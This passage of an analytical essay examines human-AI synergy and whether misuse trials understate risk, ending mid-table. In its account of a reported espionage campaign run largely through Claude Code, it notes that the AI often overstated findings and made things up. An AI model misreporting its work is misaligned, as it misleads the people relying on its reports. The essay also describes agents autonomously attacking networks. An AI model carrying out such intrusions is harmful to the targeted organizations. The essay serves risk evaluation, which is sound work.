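| Outcome | Harder chains almost never finished | All solved | Solved in every completed run |

The RAND trial and Zero Energy differ in the models, task, tools and safeguards, so we can't attribute the whole gap to human involvement. Model progress alone could explain much of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt at Zero Energy with no person involved. RAND's own agent runs are a better comparison because they used the same task, but the models and tools still changed.

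AISI's ranges also have no human scores. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long experts would take, and no one has published results on how far experts would get with an AI's help. An expert working with GPT-6.2 Astra might break into Zero Energy faster than the model does alone, or might slow it down.

### Contests between teams

Security contests come closer to a fair comparison, because everyone gets the same challenges at the same time. In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, let eight teams of AI agents compete against 403 human teams. According to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, five of the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best one beat most of the human teams but finished just outside their top 20.

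Contest rankings may leave out an important advantage of agents, which is that running more copies is easier than finding more human experts. Anthropic reports that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes, partly because several copies worked on different challenges at once. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) similarly argues that direct contests miss the greatest added risk, which comes from agents' speed and the ease of running many of them.

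Hack The Box ran a larger contest, NeuroGrid, in November 2025, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says the analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box notes that people oversaw the AI teams, so the contest compared people with AI-assisted people and had no AI-alone arm.

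*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that top teams with AI solved 27% of the challenges, 1.7 times the 16% solved by top teams without it. Across all active teams, the solve rate was 3.2 times as high with AI, so AI seems to have made less difference to how many challenges the best teams could solve. It mostly made them faster, with elite teams using AI working about four times as fast as those without it.

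Weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. Hack The Box says they often got stuck in unproductive loops because they supervised the AI too little and didn't know the tools well. But AI also helped some weaker teams solve more challenges. If the extra challenges were harder, they would have taken longer, so the slower times may not mean that AI made these teams worse.

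Teams also chose whether to enter with AI. Those that did may have been more skilled or more committed, so the differences between the groups don't isolate the effect of AI assistance. Hack The Box concludes that companies should keep people in the loop and train them to direct AI, but it sells training and so has a commercial interest in that advice. NeuroGrid can't test the advice because, unlike in the freestyle chess tournaments, no team let its AI work unsupervised.

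### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Real attackers had started handing most of the work to agents before RAND finished its trial. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

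Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from gathering information to attacking and which stolen data to keep. In two examples, the agents worked for one to six hours, while the human operator spent two to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, so the attackers had to check its claims carefully. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But a false claim that a password works is much easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because someone can try the password. A reviewer who can test claims this way should reject few correct ones, so the review is less likely to lower performance.

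The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how well it would have done alone. Choosing a target takes little time but can decide whether the operation is worth anything. The attackers had also built their own software to divide the work among agents and track it. They did this before the attack, so a count of the tactical work would probably miss it. The account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the attackers did with Claude.

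In early 2026, the security companies Wiz and Irregular found a similar division of strengths. In ten scenarios, agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves, according to CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets*. The models have improved greatly since then, but Zero Energy doesn't show whether they have overcome this weakness, because AISI chose the network for them.

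In a later analysis of misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organize and direct the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. RAND grouped its participants by technical skill. If Anthropic is right, a trial of people directing agents should also measure how well the participants manage agents, since a novice hacker may be an experienced user of agents.

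## What decides whether the person helps or hurts

In most of the cases so far, the AI did at least as well without the person, but the freestyle chess teams of 2005 beat engines playing on their own. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues can help explain the difference. It pooled the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

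### The average across 106 experiments

The experiments covered tasks as different as classifying images and writing code, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted their 370 results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. For synergy, the formula is roughly:

*g* = (pair's average score − better partner's average score) / standard deviation of individual scores

*g* also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. In the fake hotel review experiment, the pair scored 4 percentage points below the AI alone. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, *g* would be −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

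Average augmentation was +0.64, but average synergy was −0.23, a small loss. The table shows how much synergy varied.

| Experiments | Results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
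| Creating something open-ended | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The biggest factor was whether the person or the AI did better alone. The researchers who ran the hotel experiment also asked people to identify birds, using the same interface and an AI that was again 73% accurate. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so synergy was +9 points, compared with −4 in the hotel experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

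A stronger AI raises the score that the pair has to beat, which explains part of the gap between those two rows. That can't explain the bird result, though, because the pair beat 81% there, a higher score than the 73% it had to beat for the hotel reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest why creation tasks went better. An illustration or a report needs some insight but also a lot of routine filling in, which the AI can do. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each produce a complete answer, and the person then has to choose between them.

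### How much the average can tell us

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, since the search ended seven months after ChatGPT's release. The finding for creation tasks rests on 34 results, and its confidence interval includes zero.

The method also makes synergy look somewhat worse than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair with whichever partner had scored higher in that experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores is partly high by luck. Suppose the person, the AI and the pair are all equally good, and an experiment measures each with as much noise as a 30-person sample would give. True synergy would be zero, but measured synergy would average about −0.10. The bias shrinks as the gap between the partners grows, so it probably explains only a small part of the −0.23. It can't explain the gains where the person was better than the AI, because it lowers measured synergy.

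None of the four reviewers raised this problem, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. One reviewer objected that human supervision in high-stakes work is mainly meant to catch rare but very serious errors, which average scores don't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this matters and recommended measures that account for how serious each kind of error is.

Weighting mistakes by their cost can change whether a reviewer appears to help or hurt. Imagine an AI that makes 10,000 decisions, with 200 ordinary mistakes that cost $1 each and ten serious ones that cost $100 each, for a total of $1,200. A person who checks its work catches six of the serious mistakes but raises the number of ordinary ones to 500. Synergy is negative when measured by accuracy, which falls from 97.9% to 95.0%, but positive when measured by total cost, which falls to $900.

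The first draft of the paper also included experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. A reviewer found these less compelling than the paper's review of other studies and recommended cutting them, which Vaccaro and colleagues did. The published version therefore has no experiment of its own on the kind of AI that people now use most.

### The same result with generative AI

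The same team has since filled that gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By October 26, their analysis included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Average augmentation was +0.53 and average synergy was −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, average synergy was still negative, at −0.20.

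The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation, because about seven in eight had no usable AI-alone score. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers. A second AI system checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong averages or sample sizes, but larger independent checks would be better. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

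The encouraging 2024 finding that pairs gain a lot when the person is stronger than the AI doesn't clearly reappear in the newer experiments. In those, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was. When the person is stronger, the pair's gain over the person alone (augmentation) is also its gain over the better of the two (synergy), so a stronger person no longer seems to guarantee a large gain on either measure.

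Synergy was higher where the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the few earlier experiments of this kind suggest how dividing the work could help. In one described in the 2024 meta-analysis, physical therapists told an AI which features of a patient's case mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without their input and 75% for therapists alone. Another system classified the images on which it was predicted to be more accurate than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

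In both experiments the person was the weaker partner but still helped, perhaps because nobody asked them to decide when the AI was wrong. Splitting up the work doesn't always succeed, though. When people edited summaries drafted by an AI, the results were worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves.

### When overruling the AI pays off

Often the person must make the final decision. If there are only two possible answers, overruling the AI either fixes a mistake or creates one, so it raises accuracy only if the person is right more than half the times they overrule it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that when the AI is the more accurate of the two, this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy, provided that the person never changes an answer on which the two agree.

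They checked this against seven medical datasets in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used simulated AI advice. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of cases in which the doctor was right after sticking with their own answer against the AI's.

| Task | Doctor's first answer | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
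|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Synergy was positive in the bottom three rows, where more than half of the overrides were right, and negative in the other four. The doctors were also slightly better than the AI in those three rows, which fits the 2024 result.

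This happens because the weaker partner is usually wrong when the two disagree. The radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI 507 times and were right in 44% of those cases. They kept their own answer in 87% of the disagreements and were right in 46% of those, barely better than if they had chosen at random when to overrule the AI. The endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions kept their own answer in only 47% of disagreements and were right in 79% of those.

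In all four failures, doctors kept most of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up few of their correct answers when it was wrong. The radiologists kept 238 of 284 such mistakes and gave up only 21 of 223 such correct answers. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, blame the failures on a "dominance trap," in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest that the doctors deferred to the AI too little.

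People can also defer too much in other settings. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 resumes. Recruiters who knew their AI was about 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was about 85% accurate. Those with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, while those with the better one delegated more. The doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the recruiters may not have, which could explain why doctors and recruiters made opposite mistakes. The summary gives no score for the AI alone, so we can't tell whether either group of recruiters achieved synergy.

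### Conversation and feedback

A conversation gives the person more options than accepting or rejecting an answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points, which implies synergy of roughly +8 points. (Riedl and Weidmann call the whole 24 points "synergy," but they measure it from the person's solo score, so most of it is augmentation.)

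People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying it. Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. They did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

The Oxford trial also used GPT-4o, among other models, but its conversations went much worse, probably in part because participants had to decide which facts to give the model.

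People who were good at inferring what the AI knew got more out of working with it, but they were no better at answering questions alone. The amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament may have had this skill, since they knew which positions each engine misjudged.

People might improve with practice, but most experiments give them little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, first posted in December 2025, found that the typical study had one session, about 30 questions and no practice. Participants were told the right answers as they went along in only ten of the 74 papers.

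| Participants received | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Both positive results are compatible with zero, and the last row comes from only 24 of the 370 results. The clearest pattern is that explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy. That makes sense if explanations make wrong answers more convincing and people can't find out which answers were wrong.

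Where Berger and colleagues could track participants from question to question, they found that participants learned to follow a better AI if the experiment gave them useful clues. This reduces losses, but someone who follows the AI every time will only match it, and has to learn where it fails to do better.

### The eight cases compared

The table applies these ideas to the cases in the earlier sections. "Private information" means facts the person had and the AI lacked while they worked together.

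| Case | Better alone | Could the person spot AI errors? | Private information? | Physical work? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle chess | AI | Often in 2005, rarely by 2014 | Little | No | Pair in 2005, unclear by 2014 |
| Doctors, written cases | AI | Sometimes | No, by design | No | AI alone, or a near tie with the pair |
| Patients, Oxford trial | AI | Rarely | Yes, the symptoms | No | AI alone |
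| Forecasters, Berkeley pilot | AI | A few could | Little | No | AI alone |
| Novices, biology questions | AI | Rarely | No | No | AI alone on most tests |
| Biologists, virology protocol | AI | Sometimes | Little | No | Near tie between AI alone and pair |
| Novices in the laboratory | Person | Sometimes | Yes, what was on the bench | Yes | No clear difference with or without AI |
| RAND cyberattack trial | Not tested | Partly, by trying the output | Yes, what was on their screen | No, but they ran many steps by hand | Unknown |

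The AI was better alone in six of the eight cases, and the pair clearly won only in the early chess tournaments. A person seems most likely to help if they can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, give it facts it lacks, or do a part of the task that it does badly or can't do. Being better than the AI overall makes it easier to spot wrong answers, but it isn't essential, as the 2005 chess teams showed.

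Two cases fit less well. The Oxford patients had information that the AI needed, but they did worse with the AI than without it. Private information helps only if the person passes it on and can use the AI's response. In the laboratory, the task needed a person's hands, but the AI made no clear difference, so needing a person to do the work doesn't guarantee that the AI will contribute.

The biologists are a milder exception. They could recognize some of the AI's mistakes but performed only about as well as the AI, so their expertise may have kept them from making its results worse without giving them much to add.

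Outside these eight cases, a person can improve on a stronger or equal AI. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested decisions about how much stock to order, with a conventional planning algorithm available throughout. People who also had a language model's advice scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better score when people and the language model worked separately.

### As models improve and people practice

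As models improve, people's advantage in spotting errors shrinks faster than their other advantages. Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 85% accurate, the person is right in 41% of their disagreements. If the AI is 98% accurate, the person is right in only 7.5%.

Practice helps counter this, but learning from it gets harder as models improve. In 30 questions, a 75% accurate AI makes seven or eight mistakes, which is enough to learn something about its weaknesses, while a 98% accurate one will often make none. Feedback may also take months to arrive, as in medicine, and the next model may fail in different places. The recruiters' experience suggests that people will also pay less attention as models improve, which is a particular problem if their job is to catch rare but serious errors.

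Private information gives the person a more durable advantage because it doesn't depend on being cleverer than the AI. A patient knows when the headache started, and even a much more capable model can't work that out without asking. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes a similar view of teamwork and examines whether each side's decisions contain information that the other hasn't used. People can get better at passing information on, and models can get better at asking for it, as Google's symptom chatbot did. But once the AI has the facts, the person may have nothing to add to the diagnosis. Giving the AI direct access to records, cameras or sensors would also remove some of the person's advantage.

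A person can help through physical skill, which improves with practice and doesn't require being cleverer than the model. This advantage lasts until a robot or somebody else can do the work, and a better language model alone doesn't remove it. A person may also be able to test an answer they couldn't have produced, for example by running a program to see if it works. An agent with the right tools can often run the same test, so this helps most where only the person has access to what needs testing.

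Averaging a weaker forecaster's predictions with the AI's can still improve accuracy if the two make different enough errors. The more accurate the AI is relative to the person, the more their errors have to differ. Practice could even reduce this difference, if people who work with the same AI every day start to make the same mistakes it does.

Finally, some decisions belong to a person regardless of how accurate that person is. Only a patient can say whether a few more months of life are worth a treatment's side effects, and the law may require a doctor to sign the prescription. Better models don't remove these roles, though they may take over more of the surrounding work. A test that sets the goal in advance and scores only the answer doesn't measure what the person contributes by choosing the goal.

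## Do human-uplift trials understate the risk?

Human-uplift trials usually measure how well ordinary participants do with AI today. An attacker might find a better way to use the same AI, such as handing it the whole job. If so, the trial gives only a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve. It is less clear that trials understate the danger of a real attack, because an attack may also require materials, physical skill and secrecy.

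### The lower-bound argument

Suppose an attacker can do a task without AI, with AI advice, or by delegating it to an agent. If *H*, *T* and *D* are the chances of success for these three ways of working, an attacker who picks the best one has this chance:

P(attacker succeeds) = the highest of *H*, *T* and *D*

*D* differs slightly from *A*, the score of the AI alone, because somebody has to give the agent the job and use the result. If *s* is the chance that the person does this without spoiling the work, then *D* = *s* × *A*.

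A trial without an AI-alone arm estimates *H* and *T* but not *D*. *T* is a lower bound on the highest of the three. If *D* is the highest, the trial understates the attacker's chance of success by *D* − *T*.

This can change a trial's main conclusion. On the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 0.253, experts without it 0.325 and the best AI alone 0.492. A novice could have beaten the experts by handing in the AI's answers, even without doing so very reliably. Delegating beats the assisted novices' score if *s* is above 51%, and the experts' score if *s* is above 66%.

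*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes *T* / *H* as the main measure of how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. In the kidney trial, this ratio was 57.5 / 37.2, or about 1.5. It would have been 2.1 if the doctors had copied GPT-5's answers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, *T* divided by the higher of *H* and *A*, which was 0.75 in the kidney trial.

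Trials also tend to report averages, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that safety depends on the worst case, a determined attacker who uses the model well. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, but the best of them had two.

Even the highest of the three chances can understate the risk if an attacker can try more than one approach. If two independent attempts have a 20% and a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%. The option of trying again matters less for crimes in which a failed attempt is likely to bring the police.

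### Reasons to expect less risk

Real attackers are imperfect users of AI too. The formula assumes they know which way of working is best, but participants in the Oxford trial could have copied the chatbot's suggestions and mostly didn't. Wanting to hurt people doesn't make anyone better at using a chatbot. An attacker may also distrust the model, worry that the company is watching, or have nobody to ask for help. The behavior of ordinary users may be a better guide to how often attacks will succeed than the best score anyone could get.

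Many attacks also depend on steps that a language model can't carry out. Imagine that an attack needs a sound plan, materials, laboratory work and secrecy, and that the attacker has a 10% chance of managing each of the last three. Even a perfect plan would then succeed only once in 1,000 attempts. If AI advice gives a 25% chance of a sound plan and delegation gives 50%, the overall chance rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000. A trial could badly underestimate the AI's planning and still be only slightly wrong about the absolute chance of an attack. (The chance has still doubled, though, which matters if the attack could kill millions.)

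Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude 4 models wrote much better plans than those with only the internet. But Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words), access to materials and persistence. The need for tacit knowledge and materials would make a real attack harder than the trial, while persistence would make it easier, since an attacker can keep going for much longer than two days.

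High AI-alone scores have already misled people about laboratory work. Chan and colleagues note that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in the laboratory, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Yet only 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial, compared with a median forecast of 27%. Researchers can test an AI alone most easily on questions with gradable answers, but much of a real project doesn't consist of such questions.

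This is a good reason not to treat *A* as an attacker's chance of success. It's a weaker reason to assume that delegation adds nothing, because the forecasters had overestimated *assisted* novices.

A trial can also overstate the risk by giving participants more help than an attacker would have. Experts at Los Alamos sometimes suggested how to write a prompt, and Anthropic paired some biologists with specialists in language models. Researchers often turn off the safeguards that a member of the public would face. Participants also have supplies at hand and no fear of arrest. So *T* is a lower bound only for attackers with at least the same help and resources as the participants.

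### Does delegating take less skill?

Supporters of the lower-bound argument can reply that delegating to an AI may be easier than collaborating with one, because the user only has to state a goal and use the result, without judging each piece of advice. If so, people who use AI badly as an adviser might still do well with an agent.

The Oxford trial partly supports this. If participants had accepted every suggestion from the chatbot, they would have roughly doubled their score for naming conditions, but they would also have accepted many wrong suggestions. They would still have done much worse than the chatbots did when given full information, because patients have to describe the symptoms themselves.

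In the Berkeley forecasting pilot, people who mostly adopted the AI's answers did better than those who used the AI to check their own guesses, but worse than the few who questioned it closely. The groups were small, so this only hints that delegating works better than collaborating poorly but worse than collaborating well. Delegating would have made little difference for the biologists writing a virology protocol, since they did about as well as the agent.

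The cyberattack tests best support the reply. RAND's agents solved every challenge with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, though they used newer models than the trial participants had. But Hack The Box found that weaker teams with AI sometimes got stuck because they supervised it too little, and Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers stand out for how well they organize the AI's work.

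Delegating therefore takes some skill, but people can learn it on harmless projects. Someone who manages coding agents at work practices every day, and much of that skill probably carries over to other tasks, whereas few people get that kind of practice in virology. The reply is convincing for tasks with a clear goal and a digital result, but much less convincing when the agent needs facts or physical help that only the person can provide.

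### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Another criticism is that trials should start with experts. People with training know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they may be able to do something dangerous with a new model before a novice can. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may therefore get its warning long after experts gained the same ability.

Past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory. By September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. The blocks don't prove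 that the scientists meant to build a weapon, but they suggest that trained users are more than a theoretical concern for developers.

The usual answer is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 1,000 novices for every expert, and the same small share of each group wants to cause mass deaths. Experts then account for more successful attacks only if each expert is more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. If an expert has a 10% chance of success, novices account for more successful attacks once each novice's chance is above 0.01%.

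A trial of realistic size can't measure a chance that small. If none of 77 novices succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 4%. So even if every novice failed, the trial wouldn't show that experts pose the greater risk. But the calculation leaves out how much damage each attack does, and experts could probably do more.

I think both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions.

 

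Testing experts gives an earlier warning, while testing novices shows when the number of capable attackers might suddenly grow. The choice of measure also matters. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mainly speed and breadth from AI in their own field. An expert may therefore have lower augmentation than a novice and still be more dangerous.

The same review argues that evaluators should report results separately for each kind of attacker. People with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions. Organized groups can pool their skills, and insiders can get around identity checks. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

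If an agent can do the whole task, a novice who delegates to it is nearly as likely to succeed as an expert who does. Because novices outnumber experts, they would then account for a larger share of the risk.

### What the thresholds cover

Companies use these trials to help decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the point at which they say it needs stronger protections. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models.

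Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code leaves them to define their own risk tiers. It covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four.

| Threshold | Wording | Who does the work |
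|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Assisted person |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Both: a team, with AI in the specialist's role |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Assisted person |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | "enable an expert," or complete the work "without human intervention" | Either |
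| OpenAI, cyber, High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations" is one of two routes | Agent |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | "given only a high level desired goal" is one of two routes | Agent |
| Google, biology and similar threats | gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" | Assisted person; agents not mentioned |
| Google, cyber | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Assisted person; agents not mentioned |
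| EU Code of Practice | In substance, making attacks much easier for malicious people | Either |

The thresholds' wording about help and uplift, read literally, doesn't exclude agents, since a novice whose agent does the entire job has received a great deal of help. The gap is therefore mostly in the testing, because a trial of novices with a chatbot covers only one of the ways a model could cross such a threshold. In the virology protocol trial, for example, Anthropic applied its cutoff only to the biologists, although it had also run agents.

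OpenAI's cyber thresholds fit agents better, and the company acted on them without waiting for a trial of assisted people. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

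Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but finds it odd to leave them out of the company's main threat scenarios.

Companies often phrase these decisions in terms of what they can rule out. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help attackers who have basic scientific training. Ruling something out requires an upper bound on what attackers could do, but a trial of assisted people gives only a lower bound. A low score therefore isn't enough to justify leaving protections off, though a high score is a good reason to add them.

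OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. OpenAI aims to test models with the best elicitation that attackers are likely to manage, and treats any single round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling." Google warns that other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than Google's own assessors do. The average trial participant, with a few hours of practice, does not represent those people well.

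The novel-weapons threshold is even further from what novice trials measure. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. Without a model's help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

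### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement is about how much of a harmful task a person can delegate. An agent can already carry out every technical step of a cyberattack on some well-defended practice networks, so a trial that gives people chatbots probably understates the risk by a lot. The person may still have to choose the target and decide what to do with the access. In biology, an agent can do the planning and design but needs someone else to do the physical work. Evidence that novices could reliably have that work done for them would greatly strengthen the case that current trials understate the risk.

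How quickly users improve also matters, in two opposite ways. If people learn quickly, a trial of beginners soon understates what the same model can do for experienced users. But a new trial would understate it less, because its participants would be closer to the best way of working. Better software could also bring users closer to it without any practice, as it may have done for the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial.

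There is little evidence on physical steps. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which suggests that basic laboratory skills may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. Active Site's results on harder tasks suggest the opposite, since only 12% of the internet-only group produced the harmless virus.

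If physical steps are the main obstacle, even a much better plan might add little to the chance of an attack. The same trial could therefore underestimate what AI can plan and overestimate how often a real attacker would succeed. Some of the best protection would also lie outside the model. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, as a critical point to screen for dangerous work.

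## Trial designs that cover assisted and autonomous misuse

Adding an AI-alone arm would fill the biggest gap in human-uplift trials. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend one in their proposal for measuring "harmful capability uplift," the extra harm a person could do with a model beyond what ordinary tools already allow. They want every study to test at least people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. These three arms are enough to calculate augmentation and synergy, but they don't show why assisted people fall short of the AI or whether those people would do better by delegating to it. Answering those questions takes more arms, and researchers already struggle to get clear results from two.

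### What researchers who run these trials recommend

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers in the summer of 2025 for their interview study. Sixteen took part, and only one of them worked at an AI company. The study identified nine problems and nine remedies. The table pairs each problem with one remedy, though most remedies address several problems.

| Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
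| Tasks cover only some of the routes an attacker could take | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Studies give control groups different tools | Standard control conditions |
| Attackers and busy experts are hard to recruit | Studying products that companies release in stages |
| Participants differ in AI skill | Training people, or balancing the groups by skill |
| Models change during the trial | Fixed versions, guaranteed by the developer |
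| Control participants use AI anyway, or learn from people who have it | Monitoring, separate schedules and restricted laptops |
| People know whether they have AI, which may affect their results | Statistical analysis afterwards |
| Secrecy hides how a study worked | Fuller reports for approved readers |
| Results go out of date | Common tasks and baselines, so that later studies are comparable |

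The remaining remedy is to use AI to speed up the research. One interviewee suggested running a pilot with agents instead of participants, which could reveal badly designed tasks before people attempt them.

The nine remedies don't include an AI-alone arm. Paskov and colleagues left out studies that only compare people with AI because nobody in those studies interacts with a model, which is a sensible limit for a paper about interaction. But a team that already uses agents in its pilot could add an AI-alone arm with little extra work by running the agents on the final task and grading the results.

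AI skill is one of the three problems that matter most for measuring misuse. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Giving everyone the same training makes the groups more comparable, but researchers still have to decide whether the trial should represent someone with four hours of practice or someone with a year.

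Models that change mid-trial are the only problem that Paskov and colleagues rate as specific to language models. One interviewee's team noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the old version. If an update reaches everyone at once, the groups stay comparable, but the trial measures a changing product. If one group runs in March and another in May, an update in April could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site laboratory trial, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR.

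The third problem is that people may get better at using a model after the trial. An interviewee distinguished between how well people use AI for a task "right now" and how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. Trials measure current performance, but companies deciding whether to release a model often need to know the later performance. An AI-alone arm gives a partial estimate of it, because someone who has learned to delegate well should score close to the agent. That estimate could still be too low if skilled people learn to improve on the agent's work.

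### Six ways of doing one harmless task

A trial could give people with no background in electronics 20 hours to build a device that records the temperature accurately for a day. They would choose parts from a catalog that includes unsuitable ones, write a program, and assemble and calibrate the device. Staff would then test it in a temperature-controlled box. The task combines planning with manual skill, as laboratory work does, but a device that fails doesn't hurt anyone.

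The table describes six arms. The pass rates for the program are invented, to show how to read the results.

| Arm | Who makes the decisions | Program passes |
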